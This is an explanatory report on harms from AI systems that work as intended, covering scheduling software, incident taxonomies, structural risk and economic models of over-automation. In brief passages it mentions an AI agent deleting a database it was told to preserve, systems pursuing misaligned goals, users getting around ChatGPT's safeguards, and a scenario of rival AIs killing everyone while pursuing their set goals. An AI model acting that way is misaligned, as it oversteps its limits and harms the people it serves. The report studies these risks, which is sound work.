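# Societal harms from AI that works as intended, with no malicious user

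## What it means for AI to cause harm while working as intended

An AI system can do what the organisation running it wants, be used by people who mean no harm, and still leave others worse off. Researchers have described such harms in labour markets, in news and public argument, and in how people keep or lose their skills, often without a common name for them. Much of the writing about AI risk is instead about systems that go wrong or people who use them to do wrong.

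Scheduling software at Starbucks is one of the clearest cases of AI causing harm while working as intended. In 2014 Starbucks used software from the company Kronos to work out, from sales patterns and other data, which of its 130,000 baristas each shop needed and when. The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014) followed Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old single mother in San Diego who earned nine dollars an hour. Navarro rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the working week began. On the Fourth of July weekend she had to work until 11 p.m. Friday, return at 4 a.m. Saturday and start at 5 a.m. Sunday. When sales were slow, the shop sometimes sent her home early. She put off finishing a degree because she could not commit to class times, and conflict over her hours was part of the reason she and her four-year-old son had to leave her aunt's home. She feared that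 asking for steadier hours would get her fewer of them.

The software worked by Starbucks's standards. Retailers bought such programs to match staffing to demand and so cut labour costs, and managers often earned more when their staffing was efficient. Nobody set out to make Navarro's life difficult. But demand in a coffee shop is uncertain, and someone has to bear the cost of that uncertainty. When shifts are fixed, the shop pays baristas who have little to do on a quiet afternoon, whereas when shifts are flexible, a barista loses part of her pay.

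An AI system causes harm while working as intended when it achieves what its deployer wants, nobody using it is malicious, and people are still harmed. The harm need not outweigh the benefits. For example, a deployer might decide, perhaps rightly, that the benefits of cheaper staffing justify the harm.

A developer builds an AI system, a deployer puts it to use for some purpose, and a user operates it or receives its output. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the example of an insurance company that offers its customers a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the customers are the users. In the coffee shop example, Kronos was the developer and Starbucks the deployer. Navarro's aunt had no role in the arrangement but bore some of the harm.

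Later events at Starbucks support the view that the software had not malfunctioned, but they also show how hard it is to attribute such a harm to software. Within days of the article, the company promised to post hours a week ahead and make the program more flexible, according to Marketplace's *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm* (2014). Two years later, the program no longer let managers book shifts less than eight hours apart, and company policy required 14 days' notice, though The Seattle Times' *Starbucks says its scheduling practices have improved* (2016) also reported that some baristas still got three or four days. The program could therefore produce gentler schedules once Starbucks asked for them. In December 2025, the company agreed to pay $38.9 million over scheduling in New York. Investigators had counted more than half a million violations of a local scheduling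 law since 2021, and most of the workers had never had a regular schedule, according to New York City's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025). The city blamed the company's pursuit of profit and made no claim about its software, so the settlement is weak evidence about algorithms, though it does suggest that the pressure to trim hours continued beyond the 2014 version of the program.

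### Failure, misuse and externality

A system fails when it does not do what its developer or deployer intended, whether through error, bias, malfunction or misaligned goals (aims it acquired in training that differ from those its makers intended). Hoffmann describes a case from Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive. Many of them lost hours although their health had not changed. A lawsuit forced an inspection of the software, which found mistakes in its handling of diabetes and cerebral palsy and wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Like the Starbucks program, the Arkansas algorithm allotted hours and left vulnerable people with too few, but a programmer could find and correct its mistakes, while a search for errors in the Starbucks software might have found none.

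Misuse means that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. State-sponsored hackers who used ChatGPT for phishing are a clear instance.

Economists have long used the term "externality" for a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who are not party to it, whether or not anyone intends it. Smoke that drifts from a factory onto its neighbours is an example. The aunt who rearranged her evenings around a coffee shop's sales forecasts also bore an externality. Navarro is a harder case because she had accepted the job. In a textbook labour market, Starbucks would have had to bear the cost itself by paying higher wages to attract people to such irregular hours. But this depends on workers being able to bargain or leave. Navarro was afraid to ask, and most large chains used similar software.

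### Looking past the last step in the chain

In the late 2010s, people working on AI policy tended to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant unethical use, most clearly malicious use such as faking a video or arming a drone. Accidents involved systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Remedies then tend to target that step too. Governments restrict dangerous tools and punish culprits, and engineers make systems more robust, but the earlier causes remain.

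Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the part that railways may have played in the First World War. European armies planned to mobilise by train, and their interlocking timetables made mobilisation fast and all-or-nothing. A government could not easily call up half its army and wait to see what happened. One prominent account holds that this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive and uncertain powers into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. But if the account is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe by changing the choices open to statesmen, even though the trains ran exactly as their engineers had designed them to.

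Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural perspective, and structural risk has since become the usual name for risk that arises because a technology changes the incentives and environment in which people act. A practical test is whether changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the danger. It would if the agent were a terrorist planning to misuse a drone, or an engineer about to release a faulty car through carelessness. In many other situations the risk would stay about the same, because someone else in the same position would do the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

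Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include labour displacement, if AI makes it increasingly attractive to replace workers with capital, and monopoly, if AI favours firms that are already big. Their most dramatic example is about nuclear deterrence. States deter each other because each could strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war could happen without any AI weapons. All of this was conjecture in 2019, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe said that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario remained to be seen.

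By this test, the harm at Starbucks was not entirely structural, because one agent could reduce it. A kind-hearted manager could have ignored the program and helped a dozen baristas, though this would have made the shop's efficiency figures somewhat worse. Starbucks itself could do more, and did when it changed the rules in the software. But a chain that gives up flexible staffing on its own accepts higher costs than its competitors. New York City's scheduling law avoids that problem by binding fast-food employers across the city. They must all give 14 days' notice, and may schedule a closing shift followed by an opening shift only if the worker agrees in writing and gets a $100 premium. Whether a harm counts as structural thus depends partly on whether one treats a manager, a company or a legislature as the agent.

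*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that "structural" names a way of looking at any risk rather than a separate category, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Accidents can have structural causes too, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators established that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although early commentary had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The car did fail as a piece of engineering, but better vision software would not have addressed the pressures that led engineers to switch off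 the brake.

### Three categories in the International AI Safety Report

Legal scholars took up the idea of structural risk within a few years. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed accident, misuse and structural risks side by side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most widely backed survey of the field, uses a similar three-way division. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They divide risks into misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm; malfunctions, in which systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They discuss effects on the labour market and on human autonomy (people's ability to make informed choices and act on them) as systemic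 risks.

Sources use the word "systemic" differently. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, however the harm comes about. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would classify the same danger as misuse.

Bengio and colleagues' systemic category is the closest match in an official survey to harm from intended operation, but the two are not the same. Their survey covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, so it excludes a single-purpose scheduling program. In 2026 they narrowed it further to risks at the frontier of what such systems can do, which excluded bias, privacy and copyright. The 2025 edition had included these topics, along with environmental impacts. Environmental costs can also fit the definition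 of harm from intended operation, since *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) traces some of them to the ordinary integration of AI into economies and infrastructure.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, separates misuse and misalignment from mistakes and structural risks. It applies a stricter version of the 2019 test, under which a harm is structural if it arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems and if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. The paper sets structural risks aside, arguing that they form a much bigger category, often need a separate remedy for each case, and are harder for a developer to address because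 they call for new norms and institutions. It suggests that some technical work may still help. If developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, governments can regulate what the target should be.

This division of labour is reasonable for a technical paper, but it also means a leading developer has defined the category and assigned most of the work on it to others.

### What recorded incidents show

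Hoffmann instead started with past incidents. The study, published in October 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. CSET researchers had earlier examined more than 200 incidents in depth and traced the "chain of harm" in each, the series of events that led from a system's deployment to somebody's injury or loss. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in those chains. Because the researchers had not chosen those incidents at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, Hoffmann then classified a new random sample of 200 incidents to see whether the six mechanisms still fitted.

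| Mechanism | What it covers | A recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that turn photographs into fake nude images without the subject's consent |
| AI misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with a speech model from the company ElevenLabs |
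| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker causes a system to behave harmfully, or to stop | Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards shortly after its release |
| AI failures | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output | The Arkansas home-care algorithm |
| Failures of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not catch its faults | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious; reviewers ruled more than half of those invalid, and the UK cancelled visas |
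| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects in its setting | The Starbucks scheduling program |

AI failures were by far the most common mechanism in the random sample, involved in 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built a harmful one on purpose. The counts overlap because one incident can involve several mechanisms, but in most incidents nobody intended harm.

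Integration harm is the mechanism closest to this report's subject. It arises when a system works as intended, nobody designed it to be harmful, and nobody attacks or misuses it, but deploying it in a particular setting has damaging side effects. Hoffmann argues that this happens because no AI tool operates alone. A program that predicts how many customers will visit a shop looks harmless by itself, but once it is part of a workplace, its predictions determine who works and when.

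ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police, can delay the response to other emergencies. Chicago's police department introduced it in 2016. Hoffmann reports a 2024 working paper by Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, who found that over the following six years the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the number before. Officers responding to an alert could not answer emergency calls elsewhere, so dispatchers took longer to send someone to 911 calls, officers arrived later, and they were less likely to make an arrest. Correct alerts cause delays too, because they occupy patrol cars just as false alarms do. The delays harmed callers elsewhere in the city, who had no way of knowing why help was slow.

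These cases show that integration harm happens, but they are much weaker evidence of how often. The database relies on journalists, who favour striking events and topics already under debate, so Hoffmann warns that less spectacular mechanisms such as integration harm may be underrepresented. Hoffmann also names harms that the study leaves out, the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education, which seldom appear as separate events that anyone could report. In addition, CSET counts something as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the system's behaviour and the injury. That criterion covers a barista given a bad schedule, but probably not a graduate who never gets a first job because a whole industry has automated its entry-level work. The figure of 89 in 200 is therefore poor evidence that failure is the main way AI systems harm society,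 although it does support the claim that they often fail.

The study also found many harms in simple, single-purpose systems. Hoffmann concludes that harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities, so rules that apply only above a capability threshold could miss many harms. Hoffmann's proposed remedies include assessments of likely effects before deployment and mandatory incident reporting.

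### Where the boundary blurs

A company may deploy an AI system knowing that it will hurt some people, even though it does not want that to happen. In a LessWrong post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits such cases. Calling the harm an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse implies that someone wanted it. Krueger told one reader, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Without regulation, Krueger expects companies to deploy AI negligently and fail to account for its externalities. The post is about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, but the reasoning also applies to smaller harms.

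The replies were sceptical, with some reason. John Wentworth pointed out that industrial accidents are typically obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas the word "structural" sounded to him as though no one in particular was at fault. Much of the disagreement was about connotations, which do vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures that occur despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices, and this definition does imply the blamelessness that Krueger objected to.

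There was more agreement on the substance. Steven Byrnes, who defended the word "accident", described a case that fits neither label, in which two countries at war each tell a powerful AI system to win, and between them the systems kill everyone. Each system pursued the goal its side had set, and Byrnes did not think either side had necessarily misused its system.

Lawyers have finer distinctions. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed them in descending order of blame:

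- intent
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect
- recklessness, where there is a known chance of harm
- negligence, where the person should have known of that chance
- accident, where no one could have expected the person to know

Harm from intended operation can sit on any rung below the first, and it can move between rungs because how much blame a deployer deserves depends on what the deployer knows. Before August 2014, when a national newspaper described Navarro's month, Starbucks could perhaps say that it had not thought about what the schedules did to families. Afterward it could hardly plead ignorance, although the same kind of software was still doing the same kind of thing.

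Even harm by design is not cleanly separate from integration harm. Hoffmann uses the first category for online marketplaces that allegedly adjusted their search rankings to favour their own products over those of rival sellers, and the second for Starbucks, which wanted lower costs. Yet a shop that sends a barista home early saves the wages she loses. In both cases one party's gain is largely another's loss, so the classification depends on what managers intended. Hoffmann accepts that intention is a spectrum and that outsiders can seldom see how a company reached its decision, and so presumes that a borderline harm was unintended unless there is evidence otherwise.

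The first condition, that the system achieves its deployer's aim, is also imprecise, because the verdict depends on how broadly one states the aim. An audit during the pandemic found that Amazon's search engine ranked products carrying vaccine misinformation above products that debunked it. Hoffmann treats this as integration harm because the algorithms were doing their normal job of promoting popular and relevant products. But Hoffmann's definition of AI failure includes biased output, and a search engine that answers a health query with falsehoods could equally be said to have failed. Similarly, ShotSpotter was more successful at getting officers to respond to gunfire than at helping police protect people, so whether it worked depends on which of these Chicago wanted. If every aim is stated broadly enough to include the public good, no harmful system ever works as intended. It is more useful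 to judge a system by the narrower result that its deployer asked for and would check, such as labour cost per shop or alerts answered. By that measure, a system optimised for the wrong thing succeeds while doing harm, and its deployer has no commercial reason to repair it.

AI agents are systems that plan and take actions over many steps for a person or organisation, such as sending emails, running code and changing databases. An agent that breaks its instructions, for example by deleting a database it was told to preserve, is not working as intended, however capable it is and however widespread the damage. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to agents, draws the same distinction between mistakes and misalignment, which involve erroneous or unintended actions, and structural risks, which may arise when organisations deploy agents on a large scale as imperfect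 substitutes for human operators. As of March 2026, incidents involving erroneous actions had already occurred, while the structural risks were mostly theoretical.

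## Why firms may automate more than is good for them or their workers

An insurance company that replaces its claims clerks with software may cut its costs and serve its customers just as well, but leave the clerks worse off. Power looms also harmed handloom weavers while working as intended, yet few people now wish that nobody had built the looms. Economists often treat such losses as an unavoidable part of growth. In some recent models, however, firms automate so much that the economy as a whole loses, and in one of these models even the firms' owners are worse off.

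### How automation affects wages and jobs

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks, each done by either workers or capital (machines and software). Handling an insurance claim, for example, involves reading the form, checking it against the policy, phoning the customer and deciding what to pay. When software takes over the checking, the company needs fewer clerks per claim. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect, and in their model it always lowers workers' share of the value produced.

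Lower costs, however, increase the demand for workers. If the company cuts its premiums, customers buy more insurance or spend the savings on something else, and both create more work in tasks that machines cannot yet do. Over time, people also create new tasks that humans do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and it always raises both the demand for workers and their share of value.

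How automation affects workers depends partly on how good the machines are. Suppose a clerk costs $30 per claim. Software that does the job for $29 removes $30 of wages and frees only $1 for lower prices or new spending. Software that does it for $3 removes the same wages but frees $27. Mediocre technology, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, can therefore be worse for workers than excellent technology.

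The effect of automation on jobs also depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. Gies College of Business (2026) gives the example of spreadsheets, which made calculation much cheaper without eliminating accountants. Demand for analysis was elastic. Demand for claims handling may not be, since cheaper processing does not cause more car accidents.

These forces need not cancel out. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. In simulations from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation lowers the income and consumption of low-skilled workers in one scenario and raises overall consumption and output in another. With the same amount of automation, the results improve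 substantially if more workers move up into skilled jobs.

Automation can lower wages, but that alone does not mean firms automate too much. They do so only if they ignore some cost that their decisions impose on others.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find such a cost in the timing of workers' losses. In their model, wages fall in an occupation that firms automate. Workers can switch occupations only occasionally, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and become 18% less productive when they move because some of their skills do not transfer. Their income drops and later partly recovers. A clerk in this position would like to borrow against her future pay, but lenders seldom lend against income from a job she has not found yet.

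The firm compares present costs with future profits at the market interest rate, which is about 2% a year in the version of the model that Beraja and Zorzi fitted to US data. To a clerk who has used up her savings, money this year is worth far more than that rate implies. Automation lowers her income when she needs it most, and the firm has no reason to take that into account. Slower automation would cost the firm relatively little and help her a good deal.

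Beraja and Zorzi then ask what a government should do if it can tax automation but cannot fully make up for workers' inability to borrow. They give this government no desire to redistribute, and it still slows automation. Its tax on automation investment starts at about 5%, rises to around 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level.

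The tax raises social welfare by a modest 0.20%. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and later generations lose 0.08% because firms pay lower dividends. Since some people lose, the tax alone is not a Pareto improvement (a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off). In the simpler theoretical version, a tax combined with programmes that help workers change jobs can be one.

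These figures come from the version published in 2024. Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper estimated a gain of about 4%, or 6% for a government that also valued redistribution. The published version still supports slowing automation, but it replaces the 4% estimate with 0.20%, a twentieth of the size. Both versions describe the automation of routine work since 1980. In further experiments, the gains were larger when the pay gap between automated and other occupations opened faster than it did historically, so 0.20% may be too low if AI displaces people more quickly than earlier machines did.

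### The AI Layoff Trap

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, firms benefit from automating. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms can lose too, because the workers they lay off are also customers.

The model has one industry, one period and N identical firms. Each firm starts with a person in every job and chooses a share, a, of those jobs to give to AI. Each replacement saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, and each further job is harder to automate, at a rate measured by k. Output stays the same. Laid-off workers recover part of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits. The rest of the loss reduces the industry's sales, because workers spend some of their income on its products while owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on them. Each automated job reduces the industry's sales by L, which is the wage times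 the fraction of it that the worker does not recover times the fraction of income that workers spend in the industry.

Competition gives every firm an equal part of whatever customers spend. Measured per job, and compared with a world in which nobody automates, a firm's profit changes by

s·a − (k/2)·a² − L·ā

where ā is the average share of jobs automated across all N firms. (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write α for a and ℓ for L.) A firm that automates one more job keeps all of the saving s but bears only L/N of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. It therefore stops at a = (s − L/N)/k. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop earlier, at a = (s − L)/k.

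In a simplified example with invented numbers, a worker costs 40, AI that does the same job costs 10, and each layoff removes 20 from the industry's sales, so s = 30 and L = 20. With k = 40 and N = 10, each firm chooses a = (30 − 20/10)/40 = 0.70. It saves 21 in wages after paying for the AI, spends 9.8 on integration and loses 14 in sales, which leaves it 2.8 worse off than if no firm had automated. If the ten firms chose together, they would choose a = (30 − 20)/40 = 0.25, and each would be 1.25 better off than with no automation.

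Every firm can foresee this outcome, but each still does best by automating 70% of its jobs, whatever the others do. Suppose nine firms automate 70% and the tenth stops at 25%. The tenth still suffers nearly all the lost sales, has little in savings to offset them, and ends up 6.85 worse off, instead of the 2.8 it would lose by automating 70% too. If the other nine stop at 25% and the tenth automates 70%, the tenth gains 5.3. This is close to a pure case of structural risk, because one firm's restraint would lower the industry's automation only from 70% to 65.5%.

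With more competitors, each firm bears a smaller part of the damage. The same numbers give:

| Number of firms | Share of jobs each automates | Change in each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | −2.80 |
| 100 | 0.745 | −3.65 |

A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it automates the right amount from its owners' point of view. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect excess automation to be worst in fragmented industries rather than among dominant technology companies.

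Better AI does not remove the problem. If AI only becomes cheaper, the share of work each firm chooses to automate on its own and the share firms would choose jointly both rise, and the gap between them stays the same until one reaches 100%. If AI also produces more per job than a person did, each firm automates more to try to win customers from its rivals. Because they all do this, market shares don't change, and the extra automation is excess. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect.

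Falling wages curb automation, but only very late. Laid-off people compete for the remaining jobs, which pushes wages down, and firms save less by replacing lower-paid workers. In the example, ten firms would stop automating altogether only once the wage had fallen from 40 to about 10.5, barely more than the AI costs.

The firms also cannot easily agree to hold back. If five of the ten formed a pact, they would take account of half the lost sales and automate 50% of their jobs, while the other five would still automate 70%. Only a pact of all ten would bring the figure down to 25%, and each member would gain by cheating. The others would struggle to detect this because they cannot see inside its offices. Workers can bargain for severance pay, which replaces some of the lost spending. But much of the damage falls on the owners of rival firms, and a company's workers do not bargain on behalf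 of those owners.

All of this is theory. It predicts that profits should fall where many competing firms lay people off at once, whereas cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large enough to show this, and they present the trap as a vulnerability in the economy rather than a current crisis.

### Whether the spending is really lost

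When a second bakery opens on a street, the first one loses sales and customers get cheaper bread. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect that works purely through prices. In a well-functioning market, it moves money from one person to another without wasting anything, so no tax is needed to correct it.

Albrecht's *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* uses this reasoning against a scenario from the research firm Citrini in which AI layoffs drag down the whole economy. If AI reduces the revenue of ServiceNow, a business software company, ServiceNow's customers have lower costs. Albrecht adds that hospitals, builders and governments change far more slowly than software companies, so the most exposed firms are a poor guide to the whole economy.

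Albrecht's objection also applies to the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who cite the Citrini scenario, although Albrecht was not responding to them. In the model, each firm produces the same amount however much it automates, so weaker spending only lowers prices, and buyers get the same goods for less money. The model measures welfare by adding up profits and wages in money, which leaves out this gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a version of this point for AI that raises output, saying that their measure then understates the real gains to consumers.

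The objection weakens the claim that automation beyond the joint optimum is pure waste, but laid-off workers are still worse off. The industry sells the same quantity of goods as before. Workers have less to spend, while customers from outside the industry spend as much as they did, so workers get a smaller share of the goods and outsiders get a larger one.

A deeper objection is that lower interest rates could restore the spending lost to automation. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. In a frictionless economy, the extra saving pushes interest rates down until other people borrow and invest it, and total spending recovers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that an automation tax would then have no efficiency justification. They reply that interest rates cannot fall far enough if they are already near zero, and that lower rates do not help displaced workers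 who cannot borrow. Beraja and Zorzi study the same borrowing friction. These replies are reasonable, but they are not part of the formal model, which has no saving or interest rate. A fuller version is still in preparation. For now, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have shown how over-automation could arise in an economy that fails to replace lost spending, but not how often real economies fail in this way.

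The sign of the effect is also uncertain. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, such as building data centres and power stations, each layoff would add to demand, so L would be negative and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have typically suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

### Taxing automation, and the alternatives

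The standard remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the cost they impose on others. In the example, each layoff destroys 20 in sales and nine-tenths of that loss falls on other firms, so the tax is 18 per automated job. The firm's saving drops from 30 to 12, and it chooses a = (12 − 2)/40 = 0.25, the same as if all ten firms had decided together.

Whether the firms would gain from the tax depends on where the money goes. Each pays 4.5 in tax per job it started with (18 times 0.25). If the government returns this in equal lump sums, each firm keeps the full gain of 1.25. If none of it comes back, even indirectly through higher sales, each firm is 3.25 worse off than with no automation, which is slightly worse than the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour using the revenue to support and retrain displaced workers, which would reduce the lost spending, and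 so the tax needed, in later years.

Getting L wrong can cost firms as much as doing nothing. In the example, the right tax of 18 raises each firm's profit by 4.05 once the government has returned the revenue. If every displaced worker quickly found an equally good job, L would be zero, and untaxed firms would automate 75% of their jobs and gain 11.25 each. The same tax would then cut automation to 30% and the gain to 7.2, a loss of 4.05 even with the revenue returned. The case for the tax therefore depends on an estimate of how much pay displaced workers recover, which may be hard to know in advance.

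An automation tax also has practical problems. Governments would have to identify automated jobs from payroll and purchasing records, and a country that acted alone might drive automation abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if the tax is set too low, firms avoid paying for part of the harm. It also discusses taxes with a more modest purpose, which is to fund regulators' enforcement of rules. Beraja and Zorzi note that many tax codes subsidise investment in machinery, so their results may justify only a temporary cut in subsidies, similar to South Korea's reduction in tax credits for automation.

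Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that other well-known policies would not eliminate over-automation. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so the choice that maximises profit before tax also maximises it afterwards. A universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, adds the same amount to sales however many people a firm lays off. Giving workers shares in their companies reduces over-automation, because some of the profit returns as spending, but cannot eliminate it while workers spend part of their income elsewhere.

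Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the result on basic income follows from how the model defines it. The criticism is partly right. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas represent basic income as a constant, which cannot affect a firm's choice, and they warn against treating their result as a verdict on every such scheme. Santens argues that a secure income would let people retrain or hold out for a better job, so they would recover more of their lost pay and L would shrink. That is possible, but Santens's evidence is weak. A study of Alaska's annual payments to residents found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work, which is little evidence of whether laid-off workers find better jobs.

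Santens also objects to taxing automation as though it were pollution. Santens thinks that automating work is usually good and that the trouble comes from making people's income depend on having a job. Santens would still tax automation, but to pay for a dividend to everyone rather than to slow automation down.

Direct help for displaced workers is an alternative to a tax. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends trying out wage insurance, which covers part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, alongside applied training and better data collection. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of their tax through direct help would take about $19,000 for the average automated worker, or $1.1 trillion in all. By comparison, at its 2022 budget, the US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade would cost $27.6 billion on the same long-run basis.

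Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, would rather change what companies build. They argue that AI could extend workers' judgment, help them learn faster and create new tasks for them, but that developers and employers have too little incentive to pursue this. They consider nine policy directions, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. In the task model's terms, they want more reinstatement rather than less displacement. The economist Joshua Gans shares their wish for more equal outcomes but complains in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that they never make clear what would count as pro-worker, writing, "I don't know what pro-Worker AI really is". This is a serious difficulty for anyone writing a subsidy rule, because the same tool can help one clerk do her job and let her employer dismiss another.

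### Harm without inefficiency

Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. An outcome can meet this weak standard even if a clerk loses her career so that policyholders can save a few dollars each. She has still been harmed, even if the policyholders' combined savings exceed her losses. In that case they could compensate her, but usually nobody does.

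In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) describe an economy in which automation is efficient even though it lowers long-run output. In some careers, people can do senior tasks only if they gained experience doing junior tasks when they were young. Automating the junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay, since experienced workers have cheap machines to work with. In their model, if senior tasks account for 60% of the value produced, junior pay starts at 0.40 and senior pay at 0.60. If automation becomes just cheap enough to push junior pay down to 0.39, senior pay rises to about 0.61.

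A young worker choosing a career would thus give up 0.01 now to gain about the same amount decades later, which is a loss for anyone who prefers money sooner. Some therefore choose other work that needs no experience, and a generation later the economy has fewer experienced people. If automation saves only a little, this loss of experience outweighs the saving and total output falls, but output still rises if the saving is large.

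Markets in this model work perfectly, with firms taking all costs into account and workers able to borrow freely. Any policy that prevented the decline would hurt someone, notably workers who were already senior when the machines arrived, because they get higher pay without having worked for the lower junior wage. The decline itself mostly hurts people who have not started work yet. Asriyan and colleagues find some support for the mechanism in data on American robots. Where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce grew older and pay rose more steeply with age. They estimate that robots still raised total output, but that people leaving the labour force offset almost all of the growth in GDP. Whether AI will follow the same pattern depends on how much it saves and on whether it replaces junior or senior work.

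Distribution also becomes the only problem if AI gets cheap enough and easy enough to install. In the ten-firm example, if AI cost nothing and integration were half as hard (s = 40 and k = 20), the firms would replace every worker even if they decided together. They would no longer be automating more than is good for them, so an automation tax would have nothing to correct, but the workers would still have lost their jobs. For that situation, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on profits to fund a universal basic income, although they found both policies useless against the trap.

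## What employment data show so far

Researchers in several countries have found that employers are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of office work that AI does well, but employment records show nothing like the wholesale replacement of workers in the last example. The researchers disagree about how much of the decline in hiring AI has caused.

### How researchers look for displacement

Payroll records show that a job was lost but not why, so economists first identify where AI's effects should appear. They usually start with AI exposure, the degree to which AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published a commonly used set of exposure scores in 2024. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, while home health aides are not.

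A high exposure score does not show that anyone in the occupation uses AI or that employers will need fewer people. Customers may buy much more of a service once it gets cheaper, and the exposure measures in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) do not account for that response. Records of actual use help a little. Anthropic publishes an index, limited to its own Claude models, of how people use them in different occupations. It separates automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, in which the user works on the task with the model.

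Economists compare occupations that are more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. Payroll records let them count jobs accurately within weeks, but the records cover only firms that use a particular payroll company and omit people whom nobody hired. Household surveys include people without jobs, but few of any one age and education level. Government registers like Denmark's cover nearly everyone and link workers to employers, but researchers get them late. In firm surveys, statisticians ask managers whether AI changed their headcount, but a manager who never advertised a vacancy may not think of that as a change.

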